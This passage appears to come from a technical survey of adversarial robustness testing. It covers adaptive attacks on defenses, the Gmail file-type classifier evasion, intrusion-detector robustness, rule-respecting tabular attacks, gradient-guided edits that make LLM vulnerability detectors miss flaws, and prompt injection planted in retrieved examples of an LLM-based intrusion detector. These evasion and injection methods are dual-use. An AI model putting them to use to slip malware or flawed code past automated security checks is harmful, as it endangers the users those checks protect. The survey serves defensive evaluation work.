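A search designed for an undefended model may fail against a defended one even when the defended model is still vulnerable, so the tester has to study the defense and adapt the search to it. Researchers learned this from a long series of broken defenses, which *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts. Carlini and Wagner got past all ten detection methods they examined. Other researchers later found that seven of nine defenses accepted at a leading conference in 2018 relied on obscured gradients, and got around all seven. Another group then broke all thirteen defenses it evaluated, which dated from 2018 to 2020.

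According to *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), that last study, by Tramèr and colleagues, made adapting the attack a requirement. *0%, 45%, or 99%* also connects limits on what a tester may withhold from the attacker with Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except the key. A defense that depends on keeping its design secret is fragile, since attackers can read papers, hire former employees or work out the design from the model's answers.

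Testers now usually begin with AutoAttack, the suite that produced the zero accuracies Zhang and colleagues reported. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four parts: two many-step gradient searches with different loss functions, a search for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack. The settings are fixed, so a tester can't weaken the test by choosing a bad step size. Combining different searches also makes it less likely that one quirk of a model will defeat them all. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that AutoAttack is also the standard tool for RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust image classifiers.

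AutoAttack doesn't remove the need to adapt an attack to the defense, though. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) examines defenses that add decoy classes to a model. A standard search pushes the input toward a decoy, because that is the easiest wrong answer to reach, and stops there. A decoy answer doesn't harm the defended system, so the test overstates its robustness. A larger computing budget would not fix this, because the search would still have the wrong goal.

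In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published language-model defenses and put no artificial limit on computing power. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the original evaluations of the majority had found success rates near zero.

Poor tests persist partly because good ones take a lot of work. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) cites reviews that still find non-adaptive evaluation and cherry-picked threat models. It also describes defense research as more demanding, because a defense has to hold up across many models and attackers, while an attack paper needs one success under favorable conditions. Automation could help, and *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures whether language models can break published image defenses without human help, a task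 it describes as challenging even for expert researchers.

### The Gmail study

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, applied a worst-case test to a system in daily use. Gmail can't practically run its most thorough malware scanners on every attachment. After a quick check for known malware, it identifies each file's type and sends the file to a scanner specialized for that type. Magika, a neural network that Google has also released to the public, does part of this sorting. If Magika misidentifies a PDF, the file may go to a scanner poorly suited to detecting malware in PDFs.

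In the test, the simulated attacker tried to make Magika name the wrong file type. The test limited how many bytes the attacker could change, and the altered file had to remain valid and keep working. The attacker had full knowledge of the network, which was realistic at the time because Gmail ran the same parameters that Google had published. Across seven common file formats, changing 13 bytes misled Magika in 90% of cases. Without a limit on the number of bytes, the attack succeeded in 100% of cases.

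Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, however large the file is, so thirteen bytes are a little under 1% of the network's input. The number is useful for comparing defenses, but it is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. A limit on changes to a photograph makes sense because a person might notice larger changes. Malware only has to run, so its author can rewrite thousands of bytes if that helps.

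The 90% is also how often Magika was wrong, not how often malware was delivered. To check the whole pipeline, the researchers got Gmail's permission and sent one altered malicious PDF to a second account of their own, where it arrived. The file had to get past several other checks, so the demonstration proves that delivery was possible but doesn't show how often it would work.

This was a weakness of the whole system. Testing a specialized scanner alone would have found nothing wrong, since the problem was that some files never reached it, and a team testing Magika alone would have seen only a mislabeled file, which is a minor fault in a tool for sorting files. Magika's developers had never presented it as robust to attack. Gmail adopted it because it was better at identifying ordinary files. Google reported a 12% improvement in identifying file types, which let specialized scanners examine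 11% more files. But adopting Magika also made Gmail's security depend on a component that nobody had designed to withstand an attacker.

Nasr and Fratantonio's team then tested possible defenses against an attacker who had the public code, similar training data and a full description of each method, but not the private model's parameters or secrets. Retraining the network in private cut the success rate to 35% for 10 changed bytes when the attacker had one substitute model, but training more substitutes raised it again. Keeping secret which parts of a file the network reads also helped at first, but an attacker with enough substitutes, up to 4,096, could exceed 90% success. Training on adversarial inputs with up to 10 changed bytes lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and raising the limit to 15 bytes pushed it below 90%. Attackers who changed more bytes than the training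 limit still succeeded almost every time.

The defense that Google deployed scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the network reads them. It uses a single round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally applies many rounds, because more scrambling would destroy the patterns that the network needs. The simulated attacker knew all this except the key, trained 512 substitute networks with other keys, and changed 50 bytes. The attack succeeded 20% of the time, though some of those successes may have been the network's ordinary mistakes on heavily altered files. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

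The drop from 90% to 20% overstates the effect of the scrambling, because the first attacker had the exact model and the second had only substitutes. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that someone who obtained the key and the parameters could still mislead the network, as could someone able to submit a very large number of files. The defense removes most of the advantage that attackers gained from the public release, which was its practical aim.

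### Conflicting results for random forests

Several 2026 studies of intrusion detectors disagree about whether random forests withstand chosen changes. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* reports the most dramatic result, using 1.2 million records of traffic from internet-connected devices. Its random forest had the highest clean accuracy of the three models, 99.98%. At the smallest budget, 0.01 standard deviations, the single-step search reduced that to 26.8%, while a neural network kept 95.48%. The paper recommends that kind of network for production systems.

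A random forest has no gradients, so the researchers could not run a gradient-based search on it. Instead, they searched for inputs that would fool the neural network (a white-box test) and fed the same inputs to the forest (a transfer test). The forest's errors still count, because the changes were within the budget and a search aimed at the forest itself could only have matched that result or made it worse.

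A different problem with the comparison is that the network's 95.48% is only an upper limit on its worst-case accuracy. A 40-step search at the same budget lowered that limit to 85.4%, and a better search might lower it further. Two upper limits can't show which model is more robust. Ranking the network above the forest would have required a guarantee that the network's accuracy stays above 26.8%.

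The forest's scores under attack are also suspicious because they nearly match those of a program that labels every record harmless. That program would be 26.9% accurate, since that is the share of harmless records in the test set. Its average F1 score, weighted by class size, would be 0.114, against 0.116 for the forest. The match may be partly coincidence, since the paper reports that the forest still recognized some password-guessing attacks.

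The choice of features may also have made the forest fragile. The model's inputs included each record's timestamp, port numbers and identification code, all of which the search could change. If attacks of one type happened at particular times during the recording, a forest could learn to identify them by timestamp, and a tiny shift in the timestamp might then change its classification. That would be a fault in the experiment's data, not in random forests generally. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

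Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, removed those fields and got the opposite result. He trained four detectors on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, another collection of network traffic, and set each to raise false alarms on about 1% of harmless records. The search could change 42 of the 82 features, mostly the size, number and timing of packets that an attacker sends. It could not touch features that describe the server's replies. A budget of 0.2 roughly doubles a typical feature, and 0.5 multiplies it by about five, which Zaro treats as a stress test and not as a realistic attacker. The share of attacks detected at 0.5 was:

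| Changes | Convolutional network | Transformer | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 96.7% | 98.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Many-step search on a substitute | 75.8% | 97.4% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| White-box many-step search | 22.0% | 82.4% | – | – |
| Query-based search | 18.7% | 66.7% | 99.8% | 99.3% |

The first column compares noise and attack directly, because the features and the budget are the same in every row. Random changes lowered the convolutional network's detection rate by about three points, while searches lowered it by about 80.

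The query-based search also found more errors than the white-box search, although it had less information about the model. A particular white-box program can miss errors that a cruder program finds. *Categorical Robustness Assessment* assumes that a model which withstands white-box attacks must withstand black-box ones, but this is certain only if the white-box attacker is perfect. Part of the difference between the two searches may come from the samples, because the query-based search ran on fewer records with a different mix of attacks.

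For the two tree-based models, Zaro went further than a search. A decision tree divides the possible inputs into a finite number of boxes, so a solver can check whether any permitted change to a record would get it past the detector. If the solver proves that no such change exists, the detector is safe on that record within the budget. For the random forest, the proofs covered at least 99.8% of attack records at a budget of 0.2 and at least 98.8% at 0.5. At 0.5, the evasions that the solver found showed that the true share of safe records was at most 99.3%, and an ordinary search could have supplied only this upper bound.

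Zaro hadn't expected the trees to do so well. He suggests that they rely heavily on features the simulated attacker couldn't change, though he didn't verify this. Random forests did much worse in other studies that let the attacker change every feature. On UNSW-NB15, Rajhans and Khawarey's random forest had a robustness index of only 0.184 against Square Attack, but 0.844 against HopSkipJump. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, ran eight kinds of search against one neural network and tested the resulting inputs on fifteen models, using 6.3 million records from several networks. The share of attacks that a random forest caught fell from 97% to 65%. The second figure covers both altered and unaltered attacks, and the forest caught only about 30% of the altered ones, calculated from the number of each. LightGBM, another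 tree-based method, did much better, falling from 98% to 87% on the same mixed set.

A team choosing a detector has to test its own model with its own features and decide which of those features an attacker could change, rather than just pick a type of model from these papers.

Even a proof covers only altered versions of the attacks in the test, so an intruder may still get in with a new kind of attack. Zaro also retrained each detector with one family of attacks left out, such as password guessing or port scanning, and measured how much of that family it caught. The random forest caught an average of 76.2% over six families, XGBoost 40.2% and the convolutional network 25.8%. All three had detected at least 90.9% of familiar attacks under the strongest search at a budget of 0.2.

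## Changing inputs within the rules of the domain

A perturbation budget limits the size of a change, but it doesn't ensure that the altered input could exist. A search that adjusts every number in a payment record can produce a card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard. Ordinary validity checks would reject that record before the fraud detector scored it, so the detector's error on it would do no harm. A real attacker needs an input that passes those checks and still achieves the attacker's goal.

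The phrase "logic-based input manipulation" has no settled definition. Here it means changing an input's content to make the model decide wrongly, while following the rules that keep the input valid and working. Researchers more often call these attacks "feasible" or "constrained". The word "logic" fits because many of the rules, known as domain constraints, are logical conditions that a program can check.

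### What the rules look like

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies and describes three kinds of constraint. First, the attacker can't change some fields, such as a date of birth. Second, fields can have a permitted type or range. An age might have to be a whole number from 0 to 120, and a yes-or-no field can't hold 0.5. Third, some rules relate fields to each other. For example, total debt must equal mortgage debt plus card debt.

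Rules about valid ranges and relations between fields don't specify which fields an attacker can change. A record with a changed date of birth can be valid and pass a format check, so only the threat model can exclude it, by specifying that the attacker cannot change that field.

Public loan data from Lending Club, a US lender, supplies two relations between fields. A borrower can't have more open credit accounts than accounts in total:

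$$\text{open accounts} \le \text{total accounts}.$$

And the monthly instalment $I$ follows from the amount borrowed $A$, the monthly interest rate $r$ and the number of months $t$:

$$I = \frac{A\,r\,(1+r)^t}{(1+r)^t-1}.$$

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) expresses domain rules in a short grammar of arithmetic, comparisons, "and", "or" and lists of permitted values. The grammar covers every rule in the paper's four datasets, which describe loans, web addresses, botnet traffic and intensive-care patients.

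### A small loan application

Suppose someone applies for a $10,000 loan over 36 months at 1% interest a month. The table shows the original application, a version with random noise in three fields, and a version in which someone has changed the amount and the term and recalculated the instalment.

| Field | Original | Random noise | Consistent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $10,000 | $10,140 | $9,500 |
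| Monthly rate | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Months | 36 | 36 | 60 |
| Instalment on the record | $332.14 | $329.60 | $211.32 |
| Instalment from the formula | $332.14 | $336.79 | $211.32 |
| Open accounts | 9 | 9.2 | 9 |
| Total accounts | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The noisy version is invalid because its instalment is $7.19 too low and its number of accounts, 9.2, is not a whole number. Rounding would fix the number of accounts, but if the noise moves the instalment by a random number of cents, up to $10 either way, it will hit the required value only about once in 2,000 draws. A noise test on this model would therefore consist almost entirely of records that the lender's software should reject before the model sees them.

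The consistent version passes every check, so the model has to classify it. If the model now approves the loan, the approval may be correct, since a smaller loan with lower payments may be safer. Dyrmishi and colleagues give a clearer example, in which changing an applicant's employment status from "employed" to "unemployed" also changes the right answer, even though only one field is different. A tester has to decide which changes leave the right answer the same, because validity rules only determine whether an input is allowed.

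### When the attack ignores the rules

Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, measured how often ordinary attacks produce invalid inputs. They used network records from NSL-KDD, reduced to 11 features, and web pages, half of them phishing pages, described by 10 features. They had no complete list of rules for either dataset, so they used a program to learn the rules from the data. The program started with every possible rule of a simple form and deleted each one that a genuine record broke, leaving 5,330 rules for the network records and 1,995 for the web pages.

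Up to 82% of the inputs from a many-step gradient search broke these rules. Rules that the program learned from the training data alone rejected only 1.7% of new genuine network records and 0.45% of new genuine web pages. A validity check is therefore an easy way to catch a careless attack, though a 1.7% false-alarm rate would be a burden on a busy network.

A solver then tried to repair each invalid input by changing up to a fifth of its features. Enforcing the rules this way raised the model's accuracy under attack by up to 34%. Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that constrained domains are naturally more robust than unconstrained ones such as images.

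Much of that gain may come from inputs the solver couldn't make valid. The test counted each of these as a correct answer by the model, and they made up about 40% of the inputs from the gradient search on the phishing data. That scoring is fair for this particular attack, because a working system would discard invalid inputs, but other valid inputs might still have fooled the model.

*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) repeated the phishing test with a search designed for tabular data. The search adjusts its step size to each feature and changes few features, so the solver has less to repair. Of the resulting inputs, 87.6% were both valid and misclassified, compared with at most 60% in the 2021 results. The older gradient search reached 67.1% after tuning. Because the rules were learned in the same way in both studies, most of the protection they seemed to give in 2021 came from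 the weakness of the attack.

*Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020) reached the opposite conclusion from the 2021 paper, which Sheatsley also led. Its attack kept network records within the rules during the search instead of repairing them afterwards, and caused errors more than 95% of the time. When the attacker could change only five randomly chosen features, the attack still worked about half the time.

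Rules learned from data can also be too loose, so that an input satisfies every learned rule and is still impossible. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this on a bank's marketing records, for which earlier researchers had identified four genuine rules. About 51,000 rules learned by the 2021 method accepted 99.1% of real records but rejected only 7.9% of records made to break one of the four. Another method, which learns combinations of values that can't occur together, rejected 75.1% of the rule-breaking records but accepted only 88.3% of real ones.

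To test whether the computed changes were feasible in practice, Ben-Tov and colleagues tried to make them by hand on 11 phishing pages from the web. At best, about 55% became working pages that evaded their detector. With only 11 pages, the true rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 83%. Adding the learned rules did no better than changing as few features as possible.

### Building the rules into the search

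The loan data shows most clearly how much the test's design matters. Zeng and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which loans would go bad, then attacked it with three versions of a many-step gradient search, all with the same budget. The first ignored the rules, and a filter then removed the invalid results. The second recalculated the instalment after every step. The third also locked the fields that a borrower can't change, such as credit-bureau records. The researchers ran the same comparison on online card payments, where the main rule was that a field such as card type must hold exactly one category.

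| How the test handled the rules | Valid inputs that changed the answer: loans | Valid inputs that changed the answer: card payments |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered out invalid inputs afterwards | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Repaired the input after every step | 2,071.0 | 93.7 |
| Repaired every step and locked fields | 2,832.3 | 4.3 |

The figures are averages over three runs. A developer who saw only the first row would think the loan model was almost immune to attack.

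Locking fields probably helped the attack on loans because the repair step enforced only the instalment formula, so the search could still break other rules, such as the one about open and total accounts. Locking the account fields kept those rules intact. The published percentages support this explanation, because the search changed about 2,830 answers with or without the locks, but the share of those inputs that were valid rose from 73% to 100% with the locks.

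Zeng and colleagues also report a score for how well the model ranks bad loans as riskier than good ones. The score fell from 0.308 without an attack to 0.105, both when the search ignored the rules and when it obeyed all of them. About a fifth of the loans go bad, so a random ordering would score about 0.20. The worst possible ordering, which ranks every bad loan as safer than every good one, would score about 0.11. Even within the rules, the attack reversed the ranking almost completely. After filtering, the score was 0.306, nearly the same as without an attack.

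These results are compatible with those of 2021. Let $E_{\text{valid}}$ be the worst-case error $E_{\text{worst}}$ restricted to *valid* changes, and $E_{\text{filtered}}$ the share of inputs for which an unconstrained search happens to return a valid change that causes an error. Then

$$E_{\text{filtered}} \;\le\; E_{\text{valid}} \;\le\; E_{\text{worst}}.$$

Rules can only remove options from an attacker, so they never make the worst case worse. But a filtered test doesn't measure how many options remain, because it checks only one result per input. A search that ignores an exact formula will nearly always break it, much as random noise does. The 82% in the 2021 study describes the output of one kind of search, and another search found the 2,832.3 after the tester built the rules in.

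The share of valid inputs depends heavily on the search, even when neither search accounts for the rules. On the loan data, 0.1% of the inputs from the gradient search were valid, compared with 38.9% from Square Attack, the query-based search described earlier. Filtering out invalid inputs can also change which model looks best. Under Square Attack on card payments, the neural network ranked first and XGBoost last before filtering, and the two swapped places afterwards.

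The card payment results also show that the rules can protect a model. Without the rules, the attack cut the ranking score from 0.433 to 0.075. With the rules enforced and fields locked, the score fell only to 0.412. Zeng and colleagues explain that the model relied mostly on fields the attacker couldn't change. Zaro suspected that tree-based intrusion detectors resisted his attacks for the same reason. For loans, the attacker could change fields that mattered to the model, and the rules gave almost no protection.

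The test may overstate the protection for card payments, though. It represents each category as a 1 among 0s, and the budget let each number move by at most 0.1. The original category's number would therefore always remain the largest, so the repair step would restore that category. The simulated attacker could never switch from one card type to another, although a real fraudster can use a different card.

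The loan figure counts any changed answer, so some of the 2,832.3 may be good loans that the model now rejects, a change no borrower would want. Zeng and colleagues describe their budget as a stress test, not an estimate of what an attack would cost. Training the network on adversarial inputs raised its score under the attack that follows the domain's rules from 0.105 to 0.316, but clipping extreme values before prediction did not raise it.

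A search that respects the rules can still miss adversarial inputs. Simonetto and colleagues attacked five neural networks with an older gradient search that penalizes broken rules. On the loan data, this attack left one network's accuracy unchanged at 68.3%. Their improved search, which repairs the input at each step and adjusts its step size, cut the same network's accuracy to 0.2%.

Their botnet data, with 360 rules, was much harder to attack. The improved gradient search had no effect on any of the five networks. A slower search, which keeps and recombines promising inputs, reduced one network's accuracy from 96.1% to zero, and reduced two more to zero when the search ran ten times as long. The other two kept their accuracy of about 95% throughout. The rules may protect those two, or an even longer search might succeed. These tests on neural networks can't determine which is true, although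 Zaro's solver could settle such questions for decision trees.

### Edits that keep a program's flaw

Source code has stricter rules than a loan application. An attacker who edits vulnerable code to get it past an automated reviewer must make sure that it still compiles and still contains the flaw. Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, tested six language models as reviewers on 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions. They used five kinds of edit, all intended to leave the program's behavior unchanged.

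They also compared random edits with guided ones. Random text, inserted where the compiler ignores it, made the detector miss 13.2% of the flaws it had previously caught. When a gradient-guided search chose the text, keeping the same length and position, the detector missed 91.5%. A team that ran only the random version would report that the detector still caught about 87% of those flaws. Both edits left the code equally valid, so the difference came from the search. Randomly renaming variables was also fairly weak, causing 7% to 30% of detections to fail, depending on the model.

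The main experiment was a transfer test. Sun and colleagues ran the guided search on Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, which was not one of the six detectors, and applied the results unchanged to all six:

| Detector | Vulnerable functions flagged | Harmless functions flagged | Detections that survived all five edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0% | 16.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 22.4% | 11.0% | 0.6% |
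| CodeAstra | 69.1% | 70.0% | 5.0% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 99.0% | – | 12.3% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 36.2% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6% | 54.4% | 56.0% |

The last column uses a strict standard: a detection survives only if none of the five edits defeats it. The middle columns show that several of these detectors were poor before any attack. CodeAstra flagged harmless functions as often as vulnerable ones, so it had little detection ability for the edits to reduce. The newest model dates from August 2025, and stronger detectors might behave differently.

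GPT-5-mini resisted far better than the others, but its 56% is an upper limit because its internals aren't public, so Sun and colleagues couldn't run their search on it directly. Direct search sometimes made a large difference. One kind of edit defeated 26.9% of the detections by Qwen2.5-Coder 32B when the search ran on the 14B version and 92.6% when it ran on the 32B model itself. Using the larger Qwen model to prepare the same kind of edit for GPT-5-mini raised the edit's success rate only from 10.6% to 13.4%, which suggests that some of GPT-5-mini's resistance is real.

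Checking validity is more work for code than for a loan record. Most functions in such datasets don't compile alone, because they depend on the rest of their project. In a subset of 1,434 functions that did compile alone, all still compiled after four of the five kinds of edit. The fifth, renaming, stopped 9.1% from compiling, and Sun and colleagues counted those cases as failed attacks. They didn't prove that the edited programs behave the same as the originals, which would require running them. They also assumed that no person reads the code, but some of the guided edits look strange enough for a human reviewer or a style checker to notice.

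Three defenses each fell short. Removing text that the compiler ignores completely stopped three kinds of edit but had no effect on two others. It also changed the models' answers on unaltered code, which suggests they had been relying on that text. A vote over five randomly renamed copies, similar to randomized smoothing, lowered the success rate of guided renaming by only 1.6 to 8.9 percentage points. Retraining Llama on attacked code raised the share of detections that survived a new search from 0.13% to 3.88%, but lowered detection on ordinary code by 6.3 points.

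Edits that preserve a program's function can have unpredictable effects on a model if they aren't aimed at it. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Li et al., 2025) applied 19 standard ways of disguising code to programs in four languages and tested 15 language models and two coding agents. Many of the changes hurt detection, but some improved it by removing misleading clues. Models with fewer than 8 billion parameters were the least stable. Models that reason step by step did better on ordinary code but were more affected by the disguises. Such a test can show whether a detector depends on superficial features, but like a noise test, it involves no search for the most harmful edit.

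### Text that a model reads as an instruction

A language model receives both data and instructions as text, so it may follow an instruction that appears in the data. Checks on types, ranges and relations will let the instruction through, because a sentence is valid content for a text field.

*Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tests this in an intrusion detector built around a language model. The detector turns each network record into a short description, looks up similar records in a library of 2,000 labeled examples, and gives them to the model, which classifies the traffic. The researchers added instruction text to one of the retrieved examples, trying five wordings on 499 records, and counted how often the model's label changed as the attacker wanted.

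When the detector retrieved five examples, one of them altered, the attack succeeded between 0.6% and 2.4% of the time, depending on the wording. When it retrieved only the altered example, the success rate rose to between 35% and 55%. Apurba and colleagues attribute the difference to the four clean examples, which outweigh the altered one. Testing only with five examples would have made the model look almost immune to instructions, although the protection came from the clean examples.

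The low success rate doesn't make this a good detector. On unaltered data, its F1 score, averaged equally over ten types of traffic, was 0.270, compared with 0.678 for XGBoost on the same records. The one-example version scored about 0.17. Apurba and colleagues therefore propose using the system alongside a conventional classifier. A comparison with random text of the same length, like the one Sun and colleagues made for code, would show how much of the effect comes from the instruction itself.

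The defense scores each retrieved example for suspicious content and moves the worst ones down the list. With only one retrieved example, it had no effect because there was no other example to replace it. With five, it lowered the detector's F1 score for the three most blatant wordings, in one case from 0.240 to 0.161, because moving the altered example also changed the order of the legitimate ones. For the two subtler wordings, the score stayed close to its level without an attack.

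## Random errors and chosen errors in training data

An attacker who can't alter a deployed model's inputs may still be able to alter its training data. Models often do well on noise tests that flip training labels at random, because independent errors tend to cancel out. But an attacker can choose errors that all push the model in the same direction.

### Why independent errors cancel out

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagine a customs official who learns to recognize smugglers from the results of luggage searches. Each search gives the wrong result with probability $\eta$, whoever the traveler is. This is random classification noise. Suppose a candidate rule is wrong about a share $e$ of travelers. It disagrees with a recorded label when the rule is wrong and the label right, or the other way round, so its rate of disagreement is

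$$e(1-\eta) + (1-e)\eta \;=\; \eta + e(1-2\eta).$$

The correct rule disagrees with a share $\eta$ of the labels. If $\eta$ is below one half, a rule with error $\varepsilon > 0$ disagrees with a larger share, $\eta + \varepsilon(1-2\eta)$. With enough examples, the official can therefore find a good rule by choosing the one with the fewest disagreements. At $\eta = 1/2$ this no longer works, because each label is as likely to be wrong as right and every rule disagrees with half of them on average.

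More noise narrows the gap, so detecting it takes more data. Suppose one of a million candidate rules is correct, and the official wants an error below 5% with 99% confidence. About 370 clean examples are enough. Angluin and Laird's formula shows that about 42,500 are enough if 20% of the labels are wrong, and about 1.5 million if 45% are wrong. Computing time can be a separate obstacle, since they also proved that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is NP-complete even for some very simple kinds of rule. But many efficient learning methods can avoid that search. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, describes a result by Michael Kearns that adapts a broad family of these methods to random label noise at any rate below one half.

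Neural networks can tolerate even more noise when there are more than two classes. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained networks to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. For every correctly labeled example, they added 100 with labels drawn at random from the ten digits. One network still reached 91% accuracy on clean test images.

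On average, 11 of every 101 labels were correct, because ten of the random ones matched the correct digit by chance. Each wrong digit got about 10 labels. For a single image, a lead of one label is too small to rely on, since chance moves each count by about 3. But a network combines evidence from similar images. Over 6,000 images of a 7, the label 7 would appear about 66,000 times and each wrong digit about 60,000 times, give or take a few hundred. During training, the effects of the random labels mostly cancel, while the small surplus of correct labels consistently moves the network toward the right answer.

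This pooling works only if there are enough clean examples. Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 clean examples to reach 90% accuracy when there were 10 random labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were 50.

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, later proved that with $K$ classes and unlimited data, suitable networks can tolerate label errors spread evenly over the wrong classes at any rate below $(K-1)/K$. For ten digits the limit is 90%, and about 89% of the labels in the MNIST experiment were wrong. If every error changes a digit's label to the next digit, the limit drops to 50%, because all the mislabeled images of a digit then have the same wrong label.

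An overall error rate below one half can still be misleading when errors are more common on some examples than on others. Angluin and Laird give an example with two items that both belong to the class being learned. The first makes up 10% of the data and gets the wrong label 60% of the time. The second makes up the rest and gets the wrong label 48% of the time. Overall, 49.2% of the labels are wrong, but a learner that minimizes disagreements will tend to get the first item wrong, and more data will only make that mistake more likely. Averaging works only on items that get more correct labels than wrong ones, and an attacker can choose which items to mislabel.

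### How few chosen errors are enough

*Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, which Kearns and Li first presented in 1988, studies the worst case. Each training example is genuine with probability $1-\beta$; otherwise, an adversary chooses both the example and its label. The adversary knows the correct rule, the distribution of the data and the current state of the learner, and has unlimited computing power. Kearns and Li justified this model partly by unpredictable hardware faults, so it isn't limited to deliberate attacks.

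Their limit follows from a simple argument about two rules. Suppose rules A and B for detecting fraud agree on everything except one group of payments, which makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of genuine data. Rule A classes the group as fraud and rule B classes it as legitimate. The adversary spends every false example on this group and gives it the label that the correct rule would not. The learner then sees these shares of its training data:

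| Examples from the disputed group | If A is correct | If B is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled fraud | $(1-\beta)\varepsilon$ | $\beta$ |
| Labeled legitimate | $\beta$ | $(1-\beta)\varepsilon$ |

The two columns are identical when

$$\beta = (1-\beta)\varepsilon, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \beta = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

At that point, the data look the same whichever rule is correct. A learner that picks one answer for the group will have error $\varepsilon$ in one of the two cases. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the number of false examples grows in proportion. An adversary with a larger share can create the same tie by supplying genuine examples part of the time.

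For $\varepsilon = 5\%$, the limit is 4.76%. In a training set of 100,000 payments, about 4,762 false examples would contradict 4,762 genuine ones from the disputed group. The other 90,476 examples would be correct but wouldn't help the learner resolve the contradiction. With random label errors, a learner could reach the same 5% error even if nearly half its labels were wrong.

Angluin and Laird derived the same limit from the learner's side. The correct rule disagrees with at most a share $\beta$ of the examples, and a rule with error $\varepsilon$ disagrees with at least a share $\varepsilon(1-\beta)$. As long as $\beta$ is below the limit, the correct rule disagrees with fewer examples, so a learner with enough data can still tell the two rules apart.

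### What the limit assumes

Kearns and Li's limit concerns what a learner can guarantee, so it doesn't predict that poisoning 4.76% of a real training set will cause a 5% error. Their proof uses the least favorable distribution of data and a learner with no other source of information. With a few trusted labels from the disputed group, the learner could tell which labeling is correct.

The adversary is also weaker than some real attackers in one respect, because chance decides which examples it may replace. Genuine examples from the disputed group therefore mostly survive. In the "nasty noise" model, which Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced in 2002, the adversary sees the whole training set before picking which examples to corrupt. It can create a tie by relabeling half of the disputed group, so the limit for a 5% error drops from 4.76% to 2.5%.

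A learner can do better by tossing a coin for each payment in the disputed group. It will then be wrong half the time whichever rule is correct, so its average error is $\varepsilon/2$. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, worked out the lowest error that learners of this kind can guarantee:

| What the adversary can do | Lowest error, fixed answers | Lowest error, randomized answers | Limit for 5% error (fixed / randomized) |
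|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a random subset of examples (malicious noise) | $\beta/(1-\beta)$ | $\tfrac12\,\beta/(1-\beta)$ | 4.76% / 9.09% |
| Choose which examples to replace (nasty noise) | $2\beta$ | $1.5\beta$ | 2.5% / 3.33% |
| Choose which labels to change | $2\beta$ | $\beta$ | 2.5% / 5% |

The 9.09% in the first row matches Servedio's limit of $2\varepsilon/(1+2\varepsilon)$ for any learner. Blanc proved that a learner can get arbitrarily close to this limit with a reasonable amount of data. The method also works for fixed answers when no single input makes up a large share of the data, because the learner can then toss the coin once for each input and keep the result.

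The improvement is less useful for a security-sensitive model than it looks in the table, because if a detector blocks a certain kind of payment half the time, a fraudster can try again. A more practical finding is that trustworthy data helps even without labels. If the learner knows the true distribution of inputs, or has a large enough clean sample of them, the lowest randomized error under nasty noise drops from $1.5\beta$ to $\beta$.

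Kearns and Li's limit holds no matter how much computing power the learner has. Learners with limited computing time may tolerate much less. Servedio describes a general method that makes any efficient learner tolerate malicious noise at a rate of roughly $(\log s)/s$, where $s$ is the number of examples it would need without noise. For a learner that needs 10,000 examples, this rate is about 0.1%, ignoring constant factors.

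Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, asked whether letting the adversary choose which examples to corrupt makes learning harder for efficient methods. If a method must work for every data distribution, anything it can learn under malicious noise at rate $\beta$ is also learnable under nasty noise at the same rate, but the error rises from $\tau$ to about $\tau(1-\beta)+\beta$. For a learner with 5% error at the 4.76% noise limit, the error would rise to about 9.5%.

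For a single known distribution, the gap between the two kinds of noise can be arbitrarily large. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Blanc and colleagues constructed problems in which an efficient learner does well under malicious noise, but no efficient learner reaches 51% accuracy when the adversary chooses which examples to corrupt, even if it corrupts a much smaller share of them. They designed these problems to show that such a gap can exist, so the result is weak evidence of how large the gap is for an ordinary fraud detector.

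### Poisoning aimed at one decision

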